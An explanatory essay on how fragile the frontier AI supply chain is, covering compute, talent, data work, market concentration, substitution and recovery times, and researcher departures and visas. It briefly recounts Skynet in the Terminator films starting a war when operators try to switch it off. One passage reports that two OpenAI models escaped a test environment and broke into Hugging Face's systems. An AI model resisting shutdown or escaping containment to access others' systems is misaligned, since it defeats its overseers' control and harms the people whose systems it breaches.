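# How Fragile Is the Supply Chain of Frontier AI? Its Dependence on People, Companies, Machines and Recovered Technology

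## What goes into a frontier AI system, and what would make its supply fragile?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A frontier system's supply chain includes all the people, organisations, machines, materials and knowledge its development depends on, directly or through suppliers. Some of these inputs come from a handful of sources, and a few from only one, so an earthquake, a bankruptcy or a government's decision in one place could affect AI development everywhere. The severity depends on both the number of sources and whether another source could replace the lost one. The loss may end development, delay it or only make it more expensive.

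The simplest imagined case comes from James Cameron's film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). Miles Dyson, an engineer at a company called Cyberdyne Systems, is close to inventing a revolutionary microprocessor. He is reverse engineering it, which means inferring a design from a finished object, in this case the damaged processor of a killing machine from the future that a hydraulic press crushed in 1984. Dyson's chip will lead to Skynet, a military AI that starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. The heroes persuade him to help them wreck his own laboratory. Police shoot him, and he sets off the explosives as he dies. The heroes then destroy the old processor in a vat of molten steel, along with the machine that has been helping them, which insists on being destroyed so that nobody can start again from its parts.

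The plan is sound on the film's premises, because one person has the skill, one company employs him, and no factory of the 1990s could copy the object he is studying. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the heroes learn that they have only delayed the war. Cyber Research Systems, a weapons developer that took over what remained of Cyberdyne, has built Skynet. By the end there is no central computer to destroy, because Skynet is software running on machines all over the world. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) drops that storyline. In this version, the raid on Cyberdyne does erase Skynet, but an unrelated AI called Legion, which began as a cyberwarfare project, takes its place.

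These plots contain two views of technical development. In the first, development depends on a single thing, and anyone who finds and destroys it can stop development. In the second, many people are working toward the same result, so removing one of them changes little except when the product arrives and whose name is on it. The 2003 film falls between the two, because the saboteurs overlooked Cyberdyne's patents and remaining assets, and a more thorough job might have succeeded. In the 2019 film, more thorough sabotage would not have helped. The films are not evidence about real AI, but they show that we would need to find out how many independent routes lead to a frontier system and what all of those routes require. A field could have dozens of competing developers who all buy some part from a single factory, in which case both views would be partly right.

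### The inputs

Real developers need much more than Dyson had. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) uses five inputs: compute, data, talent, capital and energy. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others adapt to their own uses.) *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces how a similar set of inputs, including finished models, passes between organisations. The list comes to seven if we divide talent into researchers and everybody else, treat capital as something the developing company brings, and add technology that developers recover from others.

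Researchers design the model's structure, decide what mixture of data to train it on, and work out what went wrong when a training run fails. Part of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and cannot fully record in documents or objects. Data workers write, label, rate or check the material used to train and test models, while engineers, technicians and builders keep the chip plants and data centres running. One firm may do data work for several rivals. In the records that Cen and colleagues collected, the data company Scale AI appears as a supplier to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and in June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it.

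The developer brings together the people, machines, data and money, carries the financial risk, and owns the result. Pirrone and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, its main model of 2023, and that it burned through $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025 against revenue of $4.3 billion. Much of the money comes from hyperscalers, very large companies that own and rent out data centres. By the same account, Microsoft had put $13.8 billion into OpenAI and Amazon $8 billion into Anthropic. Each investor also supplied its partner with computing capacity, so a developer that fell out with its investor could lose both funding and computing capacity.

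Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run the system. Training passes enormous amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to improve its outputs. This work runs on accelerators, chips designed for these calculations, which a developer may own or rent from a cloud company. The supply of accelerators depends on their designers, the factories that make them, and the companies that make the factories' machines and materials. Running and cooling the chips also takes energy. Pirrone and colleagues report that Anthropic planned to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026.

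Models learn from data, which includes public web pages, material licensed from publishers, conversations with users, examples written by data workers, and text generated by other models. Access to data can depend on contracts. Cen and colleagues cite press reports that Reddit's agreement with OpenAI is worth around $70 million and that Reddit's licences with both OpenAI and Google are expected to expire in 2027.

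Recovered technology is whatever a developer obtains by taking apart, copying, buying second-hand or stealing things that others have already built. A state might dismantle a foreign chipmaking machine, or a company might train its model on the answers of a rival's, which is called distillation. Neither Pirrone and colleagues nor Cen and colleagues treat recovered technology as a separate input. The omission is understandable in a map based on press releases and news articles, since thieves don't announce what they steal. It still matters, because although Dyson had no other source for his chip, a real developer can use recovered technology to make up for research, time or supplies it lacks, which makes its supply chain harder to disrupt.

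The supply of frontier AI is better described as a network than as a chain. Cen and colleagues began with 36 providers of large models, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract every relationship the documents described between organisations. After they removed duplicates and rarely mentioned names, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained. Of the 50 entries they checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, one was wrong about the status of a deal, and four had sources they could no longer check. Because the search started from model providers and ran in English from San Francisco, the map shows more links around famous AI companies and fewer around obscure firms far upstream.

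### Concentration

The usual measure of how few suppliers a market has is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. One squares each supplier's share of the market and adds up the results:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here each s is a share between 0 and 1. A market with a single firm scores 10,000, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* notes. A firm with 90% of the market contributes 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100. The other 10% adds only 100 points if one rival holds all of it, and 10 if ten rivals hold 1% each. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 1.2 in this example. In their 2023 guidelines, the US competition authorities lowered from 2,500 to 1,800 the score above which they may presume a merger unlawful (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

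The HHI depends heavily on what the shares measure. Cen and colleagues calculated it from the number of relationships in which each company appears. For computing hardware they got 0.054, or 540 on the scale used here, equivalent to about 18 companies with equal shares. Their figure describes how widely companies deal with one another rather than who makes the sales, and they warn that revenue shares would probably have shown more concentration. Pirrone and colleagues used market shares, and their figure for accelerator design converts to roughly 7,500.

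The fragility of a supply depends on what could replace it if it were lost and how soon, which even a well-measured HHI does not measure. Suppose one company sells 90% of a country's table salt while several others keep idle plants that they could restart within a week. The HHI is above 8,100, but the likely harm is a high price. Now suppose ten equal companies sell a certain cable, giving an HHI of 1,000, but all ten buy their insulation from the same chemical works. A fire there would stop them all. HHI works well enough for competition authorities, who mostly want to know who can raise prices.

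### Substitution

Substitution can mean two things. A buyer may get the same input from another supplier, as Anthropic did when it spread its computing across Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. Or the buyer may use more of a different input, which is what economists usually mean by substitution. Pirrone and colleagues give the example of China, where developers partly make up for weaker chips by building larger clusters that use more electricity.

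How far the second kind of substitution can go is the subject of a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ it reads:

Y = [a·X₁^ρ + (1 − a)·X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, a is the weight of the first input, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which runs from zero, where neither input can replace the other, to infinity, where they are perfect substitutes. When σ is one, the formula becomes the product X₁^a × X₂^(1−a). Suppose both inputs have equal weight and a normal quantity of 1, and one of them is halved. If neither can replace the other, output falls to 50% of normal, because half of the other input goes unused. If σ is one, output falls to the square root of 0.5, about 71%. If they are perfect substitutes, it falls to the average of 0.5 and 1, or 75%.

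Those three results lie fairly close together, which might suggest that the elasticity is a technicality. Larger losses pull them apart:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with half of one input left | With a tenth left | With none left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 0% |
| 1 | 71% | 32% | 0% |
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 25% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 75% | 55% | 50% |

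A moderate shortage is therefore little guide to how an industry would cope with a severe one. Developers might not get through a year without any chips, even though they got through a year when chips were scarce. The elasticity also usually rises with time, as engineers rewrite software for other chips or find methods that need less of the scarce input.

Pirrone and colleagues place AI near the top of the table. They draw on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and argue that the five inputs "cannot compensate for each other but must all be present". This is hard to dispute when an input is completely absent, since chips can't run without power, for example. But their index of vulnerability allows the inputs to compensate for each other to some extent. They score each input on how well its supply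 chain can sustain production, raise the score to the power of a weight, multiply the five results and subtract the product from one. This is the elasticity-one case, in which abundance of one input partly offsets scarcity of another.

The weights come from a thought experiment about how much production would suffer if an input fell by 50%. Compute gets 0.40, energy 0.30, capital 0.15, talent 0.10 and data 0.05. These weights imply that halving the compute score would leave 76% of output and halving the talent score would leave 93%, so the formula is far from a weakest-link model. The low weight on talent rests on the remark that knowledge diffuses.

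With these weights the index is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the paper calls extreme vulnerability; with equal weights it is 0.55. (The paper's component scores multiply out to about 0.81 and 0.59, so the second decimal is not very reliable.) The treatment of energy is a bigger problem. An industry gets the worst possible score on consumption as soon as its electricity use grows faster than world electricity production, which would be true of any small, fast-growing industry, whether or not it was short of power. When the paper leaves out the one energy figure it rates as low-confidence, the capacity of the energy supply to sustain AI production drops to zero and the index rises to maximum vulnerability, even though the paper's sample consists of seven leading models that six developers had announced that same autumn. These problems don't undermine the argument that the inputs depend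 on one another. But the index is more useful as a ranking of concerns than as a measurement of fragility, and it includes no direct estimate of how long any supplier would take to recover.

### Time

One way to measure the fragility of a supply chain comes from the car industry. In 2011, floods in Thailand disabled one of Ford's suppliers' suppliers and stopped worldwide production of one of Ford's most profitable lines. The operations researcher David Simchi-Levi and his colleagues then spent three years working with Ford. Estimating the odds of the next flood seemed hopeless to them, so they asked what Ford would lose if a given site went down for any reason. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) uses two measures for this. The time to recover is how long a site takes to return to full function after a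 disruption. The time to survive is the longest that the whole system can continue without loss once the site is out, using stocks and other sources.

In a robust supply chain, according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, the time to survive exceeds the time to recover at every facility. If a buyer has parts for eight weeks and the supplier is back in five, customers notice nothing. If the supplier needs thirty weeks, the buyer faces about twenty-two weeks of lost or reduced production. Supply Chain Digest points out that if another plant can take over the volume by adding a second shift within a few weeks, those few weeks are the time to recover, whatever state the original plant is in. This matters especially when the interruption is deliberate. The buyer cannot lift an embargo, so the time to recover is however long it takes someone to build a replacement or find a workaround.

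When applied to Ford, the method showed that 2,773 of 4,534 supplier sites could fail without Ford losing any sales, while failures at 408 would have a very high impact. Some of the worst exposures came from suppliers that nobody considered strategic and from parts on which Ford spent relatively little, so a list of major suppliers would have missed them. The calculation assumes that Ford responds to each failure as well as possible, so real losses could be larger. It also needs recovery times, and Simchi-Levi and colleagues caution that suppliers tend to be optimistic about their own. They therefore calculated survival times first and closely questioned only the suppliers whose failure Ford could not withstand for long. Many of Ford's suppliers had survival times of under a week.

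The measures have been tested publicly at least once. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a co-author used them to forecast that the pandemic would hit supply chains hardest in mid-March, when typical companies would run out of stock. Many factories did shut down in the week of 16 March. This account comes from *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026) by Purdue University, Simchi-Levi's current employer, but the forecast had appeared in *Harvard Business Review* before the shutdowns.

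Two of the lessons from Ford apply fairly directly to AI. First, Ford had up to ten tiers of suppliers, and it knew the first tier well but the rest poorly. The map by Cen and colleagues has the same gap, so an AI developer's equivalent of the cheap and critical part would be unlikely to appear on it. Second, when a shared supplier fails, it often fails all its customers at once, and they then turn to the same backup, so a backup that could easily supply one AI company may be of little use when five need it at the same time.

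A supply chain is fragile where it has a point of failure, which is an input that meets three conditions. Few suppliers provide it, no other supplier or input can adequately replace it, and its supply takes longer to recover than its users can survive without it. Concentration alone gives the supplier power over prices. Poor substitutes do little harm when there are many independent suppliers, and a long recovery is tolerable for anyone whose stock lasts longer.

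### Stop, delay or higher price

Even a true point of failure does not necessarily end development. The mildest outcome is a higher price. If a third of the world's new accelerators failed to appear, the richest AI companies might outbid everyone else and train their next models on schedule, at greater cost, while universities and smaller firms went without. A delay is more serious, and the gap between recovery time and survival time gives a first estimate of its length. In the 2003 film, the raid on Cyberdyne delays the system by about six years. Development stops only if, for as long as it matters, nobody can resume it using existing stock, another supplier, another input or recovered technology.

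The words "for anyone" are easy to overlook, but they distinguish a loss to one developer from a loss to the whole field. If one developer collapses, its own projects stop, but its researchers can take jobs with competitors, and its rented chips go to the next customer. The field as a whole may be delayed briefly or not at all. In the 1991 film Terminator 2, destroying Cyberdyne seemed decisive because no other company was doing the same work.

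How long AI developers could withstand a halt in deliveries of new accelerators also depends on whether they want to keep today's systems running or build much larger ones. Pirrone and colleagues argue that computing capacity, unlike rare earth minerals, cannot be stockpiled, but their own calculations give computing equipment a working life of about four years. If deliveries ended tomorrow, the installed accelerators would keep working, so developers could run existing systems for years and train new ones of about the present size. They could not keep enlarging their clusters, and a company that planned to have twice as many chips next year would feel the loss almost at once. A power cut, by contrast, shuts down a data centre as soon as its batteries and generators run out, but the data centre can restart as soon as the power returns.

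## How much depends on a small number of researchers?

Pirrone and colleagues give talent a low weight because knowledge diffuses, but they also write that a small elite group of researchers designs the leading models, and they take salaries in the millions of dollars as a sign of scarcity. Both can be true, since a few hundred people may make most of the important decisions this year even though several thousand others could learn to make them. The damage from losing the few hundred would then depend on how long the others took to learn.

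### How many people do the work

The broadest recent count comes from Zeki Data, a British company that uses public information to track the careers of technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. The figure excludes managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and Zeki may have missed people who publish little about themselves. Many of the people it counted probably don't work on their company's largest model.

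Counts of all staff are less reliable. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from the newsletter thezvi, reproduces LinkedIn figures for July 2026 of 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind. But Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* describes a plan to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, so either OpenAI hired much faster than it intended or LinkedIn overstates its size. Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, calls its own staff figures for OpenAI and Anthropic approximate because headcount reports appear irregularly and may be months old. Researchers also may not be the majority of these staff. Lindsay's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* reports that about 40% of the vacancies it counted at OpenAI and Anthropic were in sales and related work.

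The workforce is also very new. In a report apparently from late 2023, The Information put OpenAI at 770 employees and Anthropic at 300. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022. If those rates still hold, at least 49% of OpenAI's researchers and engineers, and 60% of Anthropic's, have been there for less than a year. Some of these newcomers brought experience from rivals. Either the rest learn the work quickly or a small experienced core directs many of them, and we cannot determine which from headcounts.

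Author lists give another rough measure. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 (2020) had 31 authors, while Google's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) named more than 3,000, but much of that difference may come from how each company decides whom to credit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from a Chinese company, is more informative because its list of about 200 names includes data annotators and business staff. The model came close to the best of its time, so a couple of hundred people were enough, at least for a team that could draw on everything other laboratories had published.

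Some people in the industry go further and claim that only a few hundred people anywhere can do this work. Naveen Rao, who ran AI at the software company Databricks, told The Verge that fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a frontier model. Such estimates mostly come from executives, recruiters and investors, who have not published names or a test that an outsider could apply. High pay does not prove that so few people can do the work either, because a company might reasonably pay a fortune for someone only slightly better than the next candidate. If it spends $10 billion on computing, a researcher who made its use 1% more efficient would save it $100 million.

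The evidence is firmer on where researchers work and where they studied. Pirrone and colleagues cite a finding that 57% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States. The think tank MacroPolo reached this figure by tracing researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. In a wider group of strong researchers from the same conference, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. American laboratories thus depended heavily on immigrants. DeepSeek, however, did not depend on researchers returning from abroad. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University, found that more than half of DeepSeek's authors had never left China to study or work.

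### Laboratories that lost leading people

OpenAI has lost senior people more often than most of its rivals. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including the first author of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. By the end of 2024, only three of its eleven founders remained, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had started his own company. Jan Leike, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, went to Anthropic and accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" first (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was still at the frontier in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that US officials judged its GPT-5.6 similar in capability to the Anthropic models they had just restricted access to.

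The departures may still have hurt OpenAI, which might have been well ahead of everyone in 2026 if the founders of Anthropic had stayed. But the departures left the field with two strong laboratories instead of one, and a saboteur would want roughly the opposite.

Google DeepMind is the current test of how much a lab depends on a small number of researchers. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic the same week. In August Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, left with three other prominent researchers to found a start-up. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left.

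These losses are too recent to show up in Google's models, and even a visible decline would be hard to interpret. Current and former staff gave Nolan several reasons for leaving, including frustration over Google's position in the AI race. If researchers leave laboratories that are already falling behind, departures and decline will go together whether or not one causes the other. Zeki's figures give a clearer picture of the field as a whole. Of the people who left DeepMind in the preceding year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI, so at least 60% went straight to direct competitors.

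Employers sometimes try to delay these moves. DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from working for rivals for six to twelve months. The field loses their work during that time, although the length of the bar suggests that DeepMind expects most of what they know to be out of date or widely known within about a year. Other companies hire whole groups. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an incomplete record of publicly reported moves, lists 13 researchers who joined Meta in June 2025, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office.

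### Deaths and dismissals in other sciences

Economists have found several cases in which people left research for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. These cases help separate cause from effect.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly in mid-career with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a star's death, the co-authors' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. Co-authors who worked on closely related topics lost more, while working in the same place mattered less, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt their output more than losing help around the laboratory. If a star has 50 close collaborators and each loses 8% of their output, together they lose the equivalent of four researchers' work, in addition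 to the star's own.

Inventors seem to depend on one another in a similar way, even when none of them is famous. For *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used US patent and tax records to compare the co-inventors of about 4,700 inventors who died before the age of 60 with the co-inventors of matched inventors who survived. Eight years after the death, the bereaved co-inventors earned 4% less than the comparison group, and their citation-weighted patents were down by 15%. Most of the effect came from close-knit teams. People who have worked together for years know how to use each other's abilities, and a new colleague with the same skills lacks that knowledge. This may be one reason Meta wanted all three people from Zurich.

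Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) comes closest to our question because it compares people with equipment. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, and during the war Allied bombs wrecked university buildings. Some physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in German and Austrian universities lost much more than others. Waldinger found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely departments differ from one another), and the effect was still present in 1980. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments eventually recovered. Dismissing a star did far more damage than dismissing an average scientist, largely because stars attract other good scientists.

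An earlier paper by Waldinger, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), found no evidence that scientists who kept their posts became less productive when colleagues in their department lost theirs. This fits Azoulay and colleagues' result about closeness of topic, and it suggests that a large laboratory could lose a leading figure with little effect on the productivity of most of its staff.

None of these studies measures delay to a whole field. A department in Göttingen could decline for fifty years while physics moved to Princeton and continued there. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened to narrow research areas after 452 eminent life scientists died. The scientists' collaborators published less in those areas, but outsiders published roughly 8% more, and an unusually large share of the outsiders' papers became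 highly cited. Apparently some outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a living leader. An area can therefore change direction after losing its most important researcher without slowing down.

The loss to close collaborators probably carries over to AI, since frontier models are also the work of teams whose members rely on each other's judgment. The fifty-year decline probably does not. German departments had to recruit under a dictatorship, then in a ruined country, at university salaries, while an AI company with billions of dollars can replace a team in months if anyone suitable will come. Unlike a scientist who dies, a researcher who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic also goes on working and takes along what DeepMind has not published. DeepMind has introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers, according to reports that Nolan cites. This increases the unpublished knowledge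 a researcher can take, which makes each departure more damaging to the laboratory and more useful to its rival.

Waldinger's comparison also provides little evidence about whether chips matter less than people, because a bombed chemistry department could rebuild with ordinary bricks and glassware from many suppliers, while an AI company that lost its accelerators would have to wait in line for more.

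### Would someone else have found it?

Studies of researchers' deaths track what people did afterward. Older research examines whether someone else would have made the lost discoveries. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn and his co-author Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, such as calculus and the telephone, that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that once the necessary earlier work exists and enough able people are looking, someone will find the next step.

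Robert Merton, another sociologist, made the case more carefully in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries in detail. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and as many as nine in two. Merton suspected that many apparently single discoveries were multiples cut short, because rivals dropped their own work once they heard that somebody had finished. He still thought genius mattered, because a genius does the work of many others. Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. On this view, physics without Kelvin would have needed a few dozen people to find the same things, mostly later.

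In about a fifth of the cases Merton and Barber studied, independent discoveries of the same thing came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten or more years apart. In a field that moves as fast as AI, a single researcher's absence would matter a great deal if it delayed a discovery by ten years.

A statistical objection is that multiples can occur by chance. The historian Derek de Solla Price put it this way in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963): let 1,000 blindfolded men each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. The number of hands that land on a given apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of exactly k hands is

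P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

About 184 apples get two hands and 61 get three, a ratio of 3 to 1. Merton's figures, 179 and 51, are close to that. But 368 apples get none. There can therefore be a long list of multiples even while more than a third of the available discoveries go unmade for the time being. The objection weakens as more people search. With an average of three hands to an apple, only 5% of the apples stay on the tree.

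In AI today, many researchers pursue each discovery. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and did not publish the method. On 20 January 2025 two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, each released a similar model and described how they had trained it by rewarding correct answers. Merton might not have counted these as independent discoveries, because both companies knew that OpenAI had succeeded and could study what its model produced. That makes it even harder to stop development by removing a few people, because once a product is public, competitors know that the problem has a solution, and that knowledge alone saves them a lot of searching. The researchers most likely to be irreplaceable are those with an idea that nobody else is pursuing, and outsiders can rarely identify them in advance.

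### Visas and travel permits

A government decision can affect far more researchers than a single resignation. Many foreign specialists in the United States work on H-1B visas, which have an annual limit of 85,000. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, for which employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000. Mint's *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* reports that he has since extended the fee to September 2027. A federal judge in Boston blocked the fee in June 2026, and another in Oakland did so on 30 September, according to The Korea Times' *Second judge blocks Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas* (2026). A third case is on appeal.

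The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a replacement fee, a permanent charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts toward the annual limit. It may affect more AI researchers than the first fee did. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again*, the first fee fell mainly on people hired from abroad, and foreign graduates already in the country could often avoid it. The new fee makes no such exception, although universities would largely avoid it because their petitions do not count toward the limit. It was still a proposal when Pabian Law (2026) published an update on 13 November.

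$100,000 is a small expense for a laboratory that pays its researchers millions, but a large one for a start-up that wants to hire a promising graduate. A separate rule could have done more damage earlier, during researchers' training, by admitting foreign students for no more than four years at a time when many doctorates take longer. A federal court struck down that rule on 16 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*.

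Since early 2026, China has required leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that the requirement now covers the spouses and children of some of them, even for short trips. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, who did not know whether the requirement applied to every family, and the ministry concerned did not comment. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that new public rules, which took effect on 15 September, also allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security".

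American fees and Chinese permits both tend to keep Chinese researchers in China. Neither takes anyone out of the field, and people already settled in the United States can stay, so the effect on American laboratories would be gradual, as fewer Chinese graduates arrive. Bloomberg suggests that the Chinese rules could backfire, since an ambitious engineer may now leave before becoming important enough to need permission.

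### What researchers can do together

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter asking the whole board to resign and to reinstate Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. Altman was back within five days, under a new board that kept one of the old members.

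Few groups of employees have defeated their own board so quickly. They had unusual advantages, including near-unanimity, a rich employer ready to hire them, and a planned sale of their shares that the crisis had put in doubt. They were threatening to leave and continue the same work elsewhere. The episode shows that researchers can decide who runs a laboratory, but it is much harder for them to decide whether anyone builds the next model.

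The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun human understanding and control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that work. It does not ask for a slowdown now, and nobody who signed it threatened to stop working.

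More than 1,200 people signed the letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the LinkedIn counts, signatories made up 9.8% of the staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list, shows that 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which does not suggest that staff were about to strike. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI did pause some training that month, but *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in.

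The signatories disagree about what should happen next. In comments that thezvi collected, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive, while another signatory at OpenAI opposed stopping. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, wanted a plan in case a stop became necessary. A vague request probably attracted more signatures than a precise one would have, but it would be hard to organise a refusal to work in support of something so vague.

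Even if every signatory were a researcher, and not all are, they would be about 6% of the people in Zeki's count. Their absence would matter much more if the claims about a tiny elite are right, because senior people signed in disproportionate numbers. Even then, a walkout at one company would mostly help its competitors. Staff at Google and OpenAI faced this problem earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand of them signed a letter urging their employers to resist the same pressure. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that both companies were already said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down.

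## What other human work does AI development need, and how replaceable is it?

Zeki's 20,900 researchers and engineers are a small part of the workforce behind frontier AI. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train and test models, claims to have more than 30,000 experts, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). In May 2026, nearly 48,000 people were ready to join a strike at Samsung, the world's largest maker of memory chips. AI companies can replace most data workers within weeks but would struggle to replace the people who run chip plants.

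### What data workers do

After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. OpenAI described how people help to correct this in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, which gives each answer a score r such that

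P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points more should win 88%. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to produce answers with high scores. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, so a little human work improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

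The work has since become more specialised. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, trains models for Mercor in the evenings. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes how she and the rest of a 40-person team write requests based on invented cases. For example, they might ask for the developmental history of a pupil who needs special support, and supply interview notes, school records and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's responses, and Kozak thinks several hundred people work on the project.

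Developers also buy practice environments. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes an example in which a developer wants its model to make better slide presentations. A data company builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the results. The model makes presentations over and over, and training reinforces whatever earns high grades.

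Other data workers look for harmful output or label examples of it. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help build a filter for OpenAI. Sama ended the contract eight months early, in February 2022, and OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November.

The examples, rankings and training environments that data workers create remain usable after those workers leave. If all data workers stopped tomorrow, developers could keep training models on what they already own. They would soon have difficulty teaching new skills and checking new models, but they could keep operating much longer than a factory whose parts had stopped arriving.

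### From cheap labelling to paid specialists

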